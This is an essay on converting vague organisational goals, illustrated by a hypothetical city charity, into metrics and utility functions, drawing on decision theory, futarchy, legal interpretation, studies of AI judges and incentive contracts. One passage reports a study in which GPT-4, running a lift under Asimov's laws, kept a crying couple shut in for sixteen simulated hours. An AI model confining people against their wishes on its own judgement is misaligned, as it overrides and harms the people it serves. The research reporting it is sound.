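# Turning vague organisational goals into measurable utility functions

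## What it takes to turn a purpose into a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that someone choosing between actions with uncertain results can work out which one to take. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, where the chooser is usually a single person. Organisations are a harder case because they state their purpose in ordinary words, then leave the job of pursuing it to a manager on a bonus, a piece of scheduling software, a betting market or an AI agent. Each of these is an optimiser, meaning that it searches the available actions for the one that scores best, so it needs a way to score them.

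A hypothetical city charity exists "to help residents live better", and its board can fund one project next year. It could move families out of damp flats, or it could run a free advice line on debt and benefits, which would reach far more people but help each of them less. Both projects fit the stated purpose. A director who knows the city could still choose between them by deciding what the purpose leaves undefined: whether somebody sleeping rough counts as a resident, whether "better" means healthier, richer or more content, and how many callers with a slightly easier month are worth one child without asthma. Scheduling software cannot make these judgements. A new manager or a capable AI model can, but the charity would then be delegating its value judgements along with the task.

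### From a purpose to a number

A purpose is an organisation's own statement, in ordinary words, of what it is for, such as the charity's sentence. An objective is narrower, one thing the organisation wants more or less of. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of a manager launching a product, who may want profit, market share and a better reputation for quality. The charity's objectives might include less damp housing and less debt.

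A metric (decision analysts say "attribute") is a defined calculation that shows how far the organisation has met an objective. For damp housing, it could be the number of people the charity helped move, between January and December, from a home that failed a damp inspection to one that passed. Writing this down settles questions that the objective left open, such as whether a family that moves back after two months counts. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), Keeney and Gregory treat attributes as a way to clarify what an objective means as well as to measure it, and they complain that people typically give too little thought to choosing them.

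Some metrics are proxies, which *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines as indirect measures of an ultimate objective. The count of people moved measures rehousing directly, but it is only a proxy for "living better", since a family can end up in a dry flat an hour from its friends and work. The difference tends to matter more the harder an organisation tries to raise the count.

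A value function assigns numbers to sure outcomes to rank them by preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the preferences are complete (the chooser can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The entry questions whether completeness is always reasonable, since people may not be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Grant-making charities constantly face such comparisons. The usual defence of transitivity is that intransitive preferences can lose the chooser money. For example, a board might swap the advice line for the housing project, swap the housing project for a youth club, and then pay to get the advice line back, which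 would leave it with the project it started with and less money.

Abbas (2010) notes in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that ranking the outcomes is enough to choose an action when each action has one certain result. Charities can rarely be certain of their results. Suppose a charity's board is choosing between two housing schemes. Leasing existing flats would certainly house 40 families. A new building would house 100, but the planners are as likely to refuse it as to approve it, and a refusal would leave no one housed. Everyone on the board agrees that 100 families is better than 40 and 40 better than none, but this ranking doesn't determine which scheme to choose. If the board scores the three outcomes 0, 40 and 100, the building averages 50 and the lease scores 40. Scores of 0, 75 and 100 preserve the ranking, but the lease then scores 75 while the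 building still averages 50. With only a ranking, the board has no reason to prefer either set of scores, so the averages are meaningless.

What is missing is the spacing between the outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed getting at it through lotteries. Ask the board what chance of housing 100 families, with nothing otherwise, it would find exactly as good as 40 families for certain. Say the answer is three in four. Set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and the middle one follows:

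u(40 families) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75

The building at even odds is worth only 0.5, so the board should lease. The end points are arbitrary. If the bottom were 1 and the top were 5, 40 families would get 4, still three quarters of the way up. A utility function is a function of this kind, whose numbers let the chooser rank gambles by their expected number (the average weighted by probability). The method assumes that the board ought to judge gambles by such averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions on the board's preferences under which it can be represented as doing so.

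A sound metric is still not a utility function. If the board had used the number of families as its score, it would have had to accept a 40 per cent chance of the big building in place of the sure 40 homes, when it actually wants a 75 per cent chance.

### Three ways to encode the charity's purpose

An encoding is the form in which an organisation gives its purpose to the optimiser. The charity could keep its sentence and appoint a panel, perhaps three residents, a nurse and a housing officer, to judge which project helped residents live better. It must then decide who interprets the sentence. It could replace the sentence with a count of people rehoused, but then it must decide exactly what to count. Or it could ask residents to score their lives from 0 to 10 and take the average. Averaging is only one way to combine the scores, so the charity must decide which way to use.

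These three methods can give different answers. Suppose the charity works in a city of 200,000 people, all of whom answer the survey. The lease rehouses 40 families, about 160 people, and raises each person's score by three points, which raises the city's average by 0.0024. The advice line rehouses nobody but raises 10,000 callers' scores by half a point each, which raises the average by 0.025, roughly ten times as much. Anyone using the count would fund the lease, while anyone using the average would fund the advice line. The panel could choose either, perhaps for a reason that neither number reflects, such as that the families in the damp flats were the worst off in the city.

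Averaging also assumes that half a point for one caller is worth the same as half a point for another. Using lotteries to measure utility would not remove the need for this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even utilities carefully built from each person's own choices have no common unit between persons without further assumptions. Two people can give identical answers to every lottery question even though one finds the options thrilling or unbearable and the other finds them all rather poor.

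### Futarchy, or betting on a measure of success

The need for an explicit number is clearest in futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. In Hanson's *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and manage its calculation after the fact, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. To estimate the effect of a policy that nobody has yet adopted, the organisers open two conditional markets in an asset that pays in proportion to measured welfare, W. Trades in one market are void unless the new policy, N, passes, and trades in the other are void unless the status quo, Q, stays. Traders in the first market gain or lose money only if N passes, so the price there can serve as an estimate of welfare given N, written E[W|N]. N becomes law if E[W|N] is clearly higher than E[W|Q], the matching estimate for the status quo.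 Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, works through a bank bail-out, with GDP ten years later as the measure and tokens that pay one dollar per trillion dollars of GDP. If the "yes" token averages $24.94 over two weeks of trading and the "no" token $26.20, the government does not bail out the banks, cancels every "yes" trade, and a decade later pays the holders of "no" tokens according to GDP. A charity could run the same two markets on the number of people it will have rehoused in three years.

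Bets on W have to be settled, so W must be a quantity that officials can compute and that the losers will accept. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) thinks this is less difficult than it sounds. He found it reasonably clear that people in Ethiopia were on average less satisfied with their lives than people in Sweden, even though it would be hard to advise a particular Ethiopian on what to have for lunch. He calls his improved welfare measure GDP+, and its simplest version is an average of the square root of GDP in each period, discounted by a few per cent a year.

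That short formula contains several ethical choices. The discount rate sets how much later generations count. The square root makes each further unit of output count for less than the one before, which also favours safer options. If the charity's homes were scored this way, a certain 40 homes would get 6.3, while an even chance of 100 or none would get 5. A variant adds up separate square roots for groups of citizens, divided by region, age or income, for example, which favours gains to groups that have less. Hanson also raises the possibility of giving a weight of 10 per cent to any person anywhere and 50 per cent to allies and likely immigrants. Representatives would have to vote on all these choices and on the rules for changing them later.

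### Whether values and beliefs come apart

Hanson's slogan, "vote on values, bet on beliefs", depends on people being able to say what they want separately from what they think will bring it about. Tyler Cowen, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, objected in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) that values and beliefs do not separate so easily. He also thought that democracy's expressive function, keeping up public morale and cohesion, matters more than its capacity to compute good policies, and he suspected Hanson of false precision.

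Cowen gives little argument for the point about separation, but the charity example provides one. A board member who votes to count people rehoused probably wants rehousing because she wants healthier children and believes that damp flats make them ill. Her belief is now part of the measure, and the betting cannot correct it. Traders make money by forecasting rehousings, so one who knows that a cheap asthma clinic would do more for the children gains nothing from knowing it. Buterin collects criticisms that include a more deliberate version of this problem, in which a lobbyist who could not get a harmful policy adopted openly might instead lobby for an extra term in the metric that correlates closely with the policy. He also records the worry that people may disagree about the metric as much as they now disagree about policy.

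Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he did not disagree with Cowen, since he had never said that separating facts from values was easy. This seems fair, but it makes a lot depend on the voting stage. The closer a measure is to what voters want for its own sake, the fewer of their untested beliefs go into it, but the harder it tends to be to settle a bet on. The charity can count house moves by December, but the health of the children who moved may take twenty years to show.

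### What the modeller decides beforehand

Beliefs and values get mixed in the same way where there is no market. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) identify what the modeller must decide before solving starts in ordinary mathematical optimisation, the kind used to plan delivery routes or fit a machine-learning model.

One such decision is the objective function, the quantity to make as large or as small as possible. Anything the modeller leaves out of it and does not protect elsewhere in the model has no effect on the result. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, because working conditions are not part of the problem. Whose interests the objective includes depends on who helps choose it. In another of the paper's examples, a board puts the year's earnings into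 dividends, but might have put more into pay if it had included union representatives. The modeller also chooses the decision variable, meaning what the optimiser may change, and in doing so makes an assumption about who controls what. A model that treats a regulatory fine as a single dollar figure leaves out the officials and the deliberation that produce real fines.

Turning a purpose into a utility function also requires deciding what to measure and how. A transit model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. The paper's most serious example is a risk algorithm that helps allocate health services for 200 million Americans a year. Its designers had it predict future health costs instead of health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, and the algorithm systematically recommended fewer of them for medical resources.

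An organisation must also choose whether each value enters the problem as the objective or as a constraint, which rules options out. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, so solutions tend to stop at the limit. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats includes the minimum. In their transport example, private operators maximise profit subject to an agreed level of service in poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency would maximise access subject to a budget. Both versions include access and cost, but residents could get very different bus services. If the charity sets its optimiser to raise the average score subject to rehousing at least 50 people, it should expect to rehouse about 50. Making a value the sole objective can also go wrong. For example, a carmaker that put safety above everything would build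 a car that doesn't move.

Calling a decision "optimal" is therefore a weak recommendation by itself. Laufer and colleagues observe that a modeller can present any decision as the solution to some optimisation problem by narrowing the options and framing the objective suitably. For the charity, the advice line is optimal if the objective is the average of 200,000 scores, and the lease is optimal if the objective is the number of people rehoused.

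## Goals left in plain words and who interprets them

An organisation can leave its purpose as a sentence and appoint somebody to apply it. The charity's interpreter would receive the words "to help residents live better" along with a description of a case, such as the plan to lease 40 dry flats. The interpreter would return a verdict on whether the plan fits the words, or a score for how well it fits. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, write this procedure for AI systems that follow written rules as

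verdict = J(s, T(C))

Here C is the text, s is the case, T is a way of reading the text, and J is the judgement of the case under that reading. Two panels given the same text and the same case can still disagree, because one may read "live better" as health and the other as money.

A yes-or-no verdict makes a crude utility function. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a project's expected utility is the probability that the interpreter will say yes. Suppose the panel would approve of rehousing 40 families or 100, but not of rehousing nobody. The lease then scores 1, and the new building scores 0.5 because it has an even chance of getting planning permission. The board also prefers the lease, but the match is partly luck, because a guaranteed 100 homes would also score 1 and the board would have no reason to choose it over a guaranteed 40. Asking the panel to score each outcome out of ten would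 distinguish the two, provided the scores are reliable.

### Vague, ambiguous and incomplete wording

A word is vague if people agree on what it means but not on where it stops applying. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which clearly refers to height although no particular height makes someone tall. The charity's board members all know what a damp flat is, but they could still disagree about whether a patch of mould behind the wardrobe makes a flat damp.

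An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Resident" and "better" in the charity's sentence are also ambiguous. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. For example, a board that decides "harmful" means emotionally harmful must still decide how much distress counts.

A goal's wording is incomplete if a case comes up that its writers never considered. A landlord might offer the charity cheap, dry flats in the next town. Families who accepted would live better but would stop being residents, and the dictionary meaning of "resident" doesn't settle whether the board should pay for the move. In a stranger example from 2024, He and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one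 come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and was still refusing to let them out after sixteen simulated hours, when one of them was crying. Asimov's laws contain no rule for quarantine or for weighing a possible infection against certain imprisonment.

These problems need different treatment. The board can resolve an ambiguity with a definition. Defining a vague word usually just moves the argument to cases near the cut-off. If "damp" means a moisture reading above 20 per cent, the charity gets clear answers, but it treats flats at 19 and 21 per cent differently for no good reason. Incompleteness is the hardest to remove by drafting, for two reasons that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave and Caputo (2026) repeats in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. People who write rules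 don't know what facts will arise, and they haven't yet decided what they would want if those facts did arise, so somebody will have to decide when the landlord calls.

### Choosing an interpreter

The candidates differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how steady their verdicts are and who can challenge them.

| Interpreter | Knowledge | Interest in the result | Consistency | Accountability |
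|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal's authors | Know what they meant, perhaps not the new case | Often favour the plans they had in mind | Declines as they leave or forget | To whoever appointed them |
| The board | Knows the budget and the staff | High, since a bad verdict reflects on the board | Varies with membership | To members, donors and regulators |
| An outside panel | May know the residents better than the organisation | Low, unless it wants reappointment | Split votes are likely | Depends on its terms of appointment |
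| Whoever settles a bet or contract | Knows the text and the evidence submitted | Should have none, though the parties have plenty | High if it publishes and follows past rulings | To the parties, through appeal or lost business |
| A language model | Broad, but weak on what nobody wrote down | No stake in the money, but training may have given it a leaning | Cheap to repeat, but can change with the model or the prompt | Falls on whoever deployed it |

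No row is best in every column. The charity's board knows far more about the housing project than three residents and a nurse do, but it hired the director and approved the plan, so it has a motive to find that residents are living better. Publishing the reasons for each verdict helps with any of the human interpreters, because outsiders can then compare this year's interpretation of the goal with last year's.

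The person who settles a bet also influences the optimiser. If the charity ran conditional markets on its sentence, as in Hanson's futarchy, traders would make money by predicting that person's verdict. If they knew the settler cared mainly about health, they would bid up the price of the housing project, even if most residents thought that "better" meant less debt. The market price would then be a good forecast of how the settler interprets "better".

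Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that language models differ from human interpreters in three respects. They are cheap and always available, so any tendency in how they read a word affects a huge number of cases. People also tend to treat a model's confident prose as the final answer, where they might have argued with a colleague. And a court or medical body usually settles the meaning of a word through a known procedure, under its own name and subject to appeal, while a model's reading normally has none of these features. The charity could let applicants appeal from the model to the panel, but it would lose part of the saving.

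### How often AI judges disagree

He and colleagues measured disagreement between models directly. They took 56 principles from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A constitution here is a list of written principles that a developer uses in training. A model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and those judgements then shape the model's behaviour. The researchers rewrote each principle as a plain requirement, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity."

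The cases came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot's response complied with the rule. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then used 5,000 conversations to test the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

They scored disagreement by entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread:

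H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who gave answer y. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The average over all the conversations shows how unsettled a rule is in practice.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94 per cent of conversations, about a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 86 per cent about a rule requiring a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". Many of these disputes were probably about whether the rule applied at all. A chatbot's answer to a question about spreadsheets doesn't recognise a right to equality, but few people would call that a violation. The judges had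 to answer yes or no and could not say that a rule was irrelevant.

The researchers also tested how the models interpret a rule without guidance. They ran each judge with no instruction on how to read the rule (the baseline), with an instruction to read it narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and with an instruction to read it broadly, by its intended purpose. They kept only the conversations where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts and checked which one the baseline matched. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, but this varied by rule. Most models read the rule on avoiding harm or offence to non-western cultural traditions narrowly, while the broad reading dominated completely on existential risk. An organisation that gives a model its purpose without further instructions has therefore still chosen a reading, the model's default, and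 may not know whether it is narrow or broad.

The judges were mid-sized models that are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. A more capable model would probably make fewer careless errors, but greater capability may not help with a word like "benefit", whose meaning well-informed people disagree about.

### Telling the judges how to read

Courts limit their own discretion with canons, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He and colleagues turned this practice into twelve interpretive strategies that they could put in a prompt. Two were the narrow and broad readings. The other ten came from canons collected by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner:

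- **Ordinary meaning:** give words their everyday sense unless the context is technical.
- **Omitted case:** treat whatever the rule doesn't cover as outside it.
- **General terms:** apply general words generally.
- **Negative implication:** treat a list as complete, so that anything missing from it is excluded.
- **Grammar:** let sentence structure decide.
- **Whole principle:** read the rule as a unit.
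- **Consistent usage:** give a repeated word the same meaning each time.
- **Surplus meaning:** assume that every word adds something.
- **Harmonisation:** prefer readings that make the parts compatible.
- **Specific over general:** let a specific instruction override a general one.

All five judges then applied the same strategy to the same rule. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules. The third column is the plain average over the twelve strategies.

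| The response must ... | No guidance | Average with guidance | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies tie) |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
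| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 (broad, harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Guidance helped moderately. Picking a strategy at random would have cut disagreement by 9 to 24 per cent, depending on the rule. The best strategy for each rule cut it by a quarter to a third, but the best one for the rule on human control was the worst for the rule on assumptions about the user, so an organisation would have to test the strategies on each rule. Guidance can also create disagreement on cases where the judges had agreed. When He and colleagues subtracted this new disagreement from the disagreement that guidance removed, only one of the twelve strategies, surplus meaning, still helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

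They also tried rewriting the rules. A single judge, a Qwen model, read each rule in all twelve ways, as if it were twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced the disagreement. The reductions look large. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 once the rule said that the response must "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

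I would be wary of these figures for two reasons.

Judges can agree more about a reworded rule because it demands less. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new version only requires that a response not promote or condone it. Judges could disagree about whether a pasta recipe opposes torture, but it plainly doesn't promote it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change of meaning, but the new rule drops the duty to discourage and oppose torture. Another rewrite changed the meaning much more, turning "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes positive behaviour. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent.

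Relying on a single judge also missed most of the disagreement between models. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, yet the single model's verdicts on it were the most stable of all 56 rules when the reading strategy changed. Its verdicts on the rules about torture and freedom of thought changed a lot with the strategy, although the five models rarely disagreed about them. A charity that tested its sentence by questioning one model repeatedly could conclude that the wording was clear when a different model would have read it differently.

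### Whether the judges ought to agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise. They argue that if models' judgements of what serves humanity's benefit differ in 85 per cent of conversations, it is because reasonable people also disagree about it, and whoever applies the rule is making a moral choice. Training every model to give the same answer would hide that choice without removing it. They call the underlying problem ambiguity collapse, in which a model is given a term with several legitimate meanings, picks one, and presents the result as if no other reading existed.

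Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible contains passages that could count, and a yes or no from the model doesn't show that the book is a borderline case. Another example is an insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The American judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that models asked whether the installation was landscaping give an unqualified yes under some prompts and an unqualified no under others. A judge choosing between these readings would normally have to give reasons, which a higher court could reject.

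If the charity asked a model which project would do more to help residents live better, the model might choose the housing project because it interpreted "better" as "healthier". The board could then mistake the answer for a finding about housing, when it also depended on a value judgement about what "better" means.

This argument is stronger on why hidden choices matter than on how common they are. Gur-Arieh et al. give examples and classify harms, but they don't measure how often models conceal a reading that the user would have preferred. They also accept that a model must often settle on one meaning to be of any use. He et al. say that some ambiguity reflects a legitimate trade-off and don't propose to eliminate it. The two groups differ mainly on what to do when competent judges disagree about a case. He et al. would mostly change the rule or the instructions until the judges agree,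 while Gur-Arieh et al. would send the case to a person.

They describe a way of doing this from content moderation, in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy, so they can see where the text needs work. Given how differently the single judge and the five models behaved in the experiments by He and colleagues, it would be sensible to vary the model as well as the paraphrase. A charity with 300 applications a year could let the models decide the applications they all agree on and leave the rest to its panel. It should also check some of the unanimous verdicts, since models with similar training can make the same mistake.

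### Adding decided cases to the words

Caputo proposes giving the interpreter examples as well as principles. In a common-law court, a rule such as "no vehicles in the park" gets much of its meaning from past decisions about particular vehicles. Caputo thinks AI developers should build up a similar body of examples, because telling a model to be "just" doesn't give anyone a good way to predict what it will do in a new situation.

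The procedure would build on Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. After choosing a principle, each participant would decide sample cases generated from it. Someone who chose "respect privacy" might decide whether a model should help a worried parent read a teenager's messages. The system would show the same case to people who had chosen other principles. If they reached the same answer, developers could use it as a fixed point for later cases, even though the participants disagreed about the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Where principles conflict, Caputo would add higher-order principles to determine which takes priority, for example that majority opinion counts for less when basic rights are at stake.

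The charity's board and some residents could do this by deciding twenty imaginary applications before the real ones arrive. They might approve a new boiler for a pensioner, refuse a holiday for a stressed family and approve a bus pass for someone starting a job. The next interpreter, human or machine, would receive the sentence and all twenty decisions. This should reduce vagueness, because the decisions give examples of what the goal covers and what it doesn't. It would also expose ambiguity early. If half the group refuses everything unrelated to health, the board will find out before it spends any money.

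Caputo recognises that relying on cases also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which similarities matter. The boiler decision could be a precedent for heating, for pensioners or for cheap repairs, so the board needs to record its reasons, which then need interpreting too. Early decisions can also become hard to undo. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some judges deal with this by deciding only the dispute in front of them and avoiding broad theory. Caputo's scheme is still a proposal, and Caputo says experiments are needed to find out which version would improve a model's behaviour.

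### When the interpreter also pays the bonus

Suppose the charity promises its director a bonus if residents live better, and the board decides whether they did. The board can save money by saying they didn't, and a court would struggle to overrule it. The director can rely on the promise only if breaking it would hurt the board more than paying the bonus.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, work out when that is so. In their model, a firm and a worker can both see whether the worker made a valuable contribution, but neither can prove it to a court. The firm promises a bonus b for a contribution. If it breaks the promise, it keeps b, but the worker never trusts it again and leaves. If it pays, it goes on earning an expected profit of V(b) in every later period. At a discount rate of r, a steady profit of V(b) starting next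 period is worth V(b)/r today, so the firm will pay only if

V(b)/r ≥ b, or equivalently V(b) ≥ rb

A worker who understands the firm's position will believe the promise under the same condition.

Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a case that is easier to follow with the money multiplied by 100. A successful year is worth 100 to the firm and an unsuccessful one nothing. The worker chooses the probability of success, a, at a personal cost of 300a², and could earn 2 elsewhere. A bonus of b leads the worker to choose a = b/600. The firm adjusts the fixed salary so that the job is just worth taking, which leaves it with an expected profit of

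V(b) = b/6 − b²/1200 − 2

If the worker could simply trust the firm to pay, the best bonus would be 100, the full value of a success. It produces a one-in-six chance of success and a profit of 6.33 per period. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the firm needs a profit of at least 5 per period to make keeping its word worthwhile, so the worker can believe the promise. At 7 per cent it needs 7, which is more than it earns, so the worker can't. The firm can then credibly offer at most about 89, which gives weaker incentives. In this example, no bonus of any size is believable above a discount rate of about 8.5 per cent.

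The discount rate can include the chance that the relationship will end. If the firm's ordinary rate is 5 per cent and there is also a 5 per cent chance each period that the relationship ends, the combined rate is about 10.5 per cent, and the director should ignore the promise. Organisations with short grants or a board that is about to change may therefore have excellent judgement about whether residents are living better and still be unable to use it for incentives.

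A good metric can make the problem worse, because a firm that could run a profitable bonus scheme on the metric after breaking its word would lose less by breaking it. The condition becomes that using judgement alongside the metric must earn at least rb more profit than using the metric alone. In the published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) conclude that sufficiently effective explicit contracts can make every discretionary promise infeasible, including ones that would otherwise have given ideal incentives. But if the metric is too poor to support a profitable scheme alone, improving it makes the relationship more valuable and allows the firm to promise a larger discretionary bonus.

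Some firms combine measured output with managers' judgement. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. The company had been in business since 1895, so it had a reputation to lose if it withheld bonuses unfairly. An employer without such a reputation could commit in advance to a total bonus pool and use its judgement only to divide the money, since denying one worker a bonus would then save it nothing.

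In the simplest version of the model, the firm and the worker always agree about whether the year was a success. With wording like "live better", they might disagree in good faith, and the director couldn't easily tell a broken promise from a different reading. Decided cases would also help here, because both sides could compare the verdict with them.

### Whether unclear goals harm performance

Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, distinguish four kinds of goal ambiguity: in understanding the mission, in turning it into instructions, in evaluating progress, and in setting priorities among goals. They compared these with answers from a 2000 survey of federal employees about managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Agencies with more ambiguity in their instructions or their evaluation did worse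 on all four measures. Those with more ambiguous priorities had lower managerial effectiveness. The paper does not report a link between a hard-to-understand mission and worse performance.

This pattern suggests that a loose mission statement may do little damage if the organisation makes its instructions and tests of progress clear. The evidence is limited, though, because employees rated their own agencies' performance and the study compared agencies without changing anyone's goals. An agency that has to balance farming against wildlife might have both unclear goals and frustrated staff because its job is difficult. Chun and Rainey's many control variables can't rule out every such explanation. Nine years later, Jung (2014) observed in *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* that researchers had still rarely tested the link in individual government programmes.

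Goal-setting experiments give better evidence about cause, because researchers assign the goals. They usually compare people given a specific, difficult target with people told to "do your best". Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's 2002 review reported that, across meta-analyses, people with the specific target did better by an average of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means a typical person with a target would outperform about 66 per cent of those told to do their best at the lower figure, and about 79 per cent at the higher. These effects are large for an intervention that takes so little effort, though they tend to be smaller on complex tasks.

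The goal-setting experiments don't show that the charity should replace its purpose with a target. They usually make the goal harder as well as more specific, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to specificity. They also tend to measure performance by the same quantity as the target. A director told to rehouse 60 families will probably rehouse more than one told to do their best, but an experiment that counts rehoused families wouldn't detect whether they disliked where they ended up.

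Eric Eisenberg's 1984 article *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, the best-known defence of unclear goals, argues that people in an organisation can unite behind an abstract statement while each reads it differently, and that loose wording lets the organisation change course without appearing to abandon its values. Eisenberg also saw that loose wording protects people in power, who can deny having meant whatever turned out badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the same unifying effect outside organisations. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people angry about debt, housing and wages, and diplomats leave clauses open so that states with different interests can sign. Rainey and Jung (2015), in *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations*, review claims of both good and bad effects in public agencies.

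Eisenberg uses argument and examples, not measurements that we could compare with the experimental results. The benefit is also different. The experiments measure how much people get done once they have a goal, whereas Eisenberg was interested in how people with different goals manage to stay in one organisation. The charity may have donors who care about damp housing and others who care about debt, and "to help residents live better" keeps both groups. If the board uses a model to score every project and publishes the results, the donors who care about debt will be able to see how little their cause counts, and some may leave.

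## Finding the objectives behind a purpose and a metric for each

A charity that wants to replace its interpreter with numbers must first work out what "live better" covers. Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* describes decision analysts' standard procedure for this. The people responsible list everything they want and ask why each item matters until they reach the things they value in themselves. They then arrange those things in a hierarchy and choose a metric for each item at the bottom.

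### Listing what matters

Each person starts alone, because people who hear somebody else's ideas first tend to stay close to them. Keeney suggests questions for getting started. A facilitator could ask the charity's board what it would do if money were no limit, what is wrong with the way things are now, what would make a project terrible, or what other people affected by the decision would want from it. Suppose the board, the staff and a few tenants produce this combined list:

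- more families rehoused
- fewer children with breathing trouble
- shorter waits on the advice line
- better-trained advisers
- less debt
- fewer people going without food or heating
- less worry about money
- families staying close to their friends and relatives
- a good reputation with the council

Some of these are things residents would notice in their own lives, and others only help the charity do its work. Separating the two can wait. The main danger at this stage is leaving something out, because an objective that nobody writes down will never get a metric, and an optimiser will ignore it.

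### How much people leave out

In 2008 Bond and colleagues tested whether people can list their own objectives. In the first study, they asked full-time MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, a decision the students had all made for real, and to write down every relevant objective. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. Finally, they ranked their top ten.

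Of the 84 students who took part, 62 completed the forms correctly. They ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, but had listed only 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw them in print. Many of the missing objectives were important, with 71 per cent of the students having missed at least one of their own top five and 10 per cent the one they ranked first.

Students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, so in the second study executive MBA students did the ranking about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas were theirs. The omissions looked worse this time, as 79 per cent had missed one of their top five and 35 per cent had missed the most important. The students in the third study were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other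 people.

| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives they listed themselves | Relevant objectives they only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time MBA) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive MBA) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students also rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. They gave their own objectives an average of 7.4 and the ones they had missed 6.8. An irrelevant objective the researchers had added, mentoring other employees, got 2.9, so the students weren't giving everything a high score.

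Keeney found a similar pattern in a company. In 1995 he began working with Seagate Software, which the disc-drive manufacturer Seagate Technology was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The merged list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the merged list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

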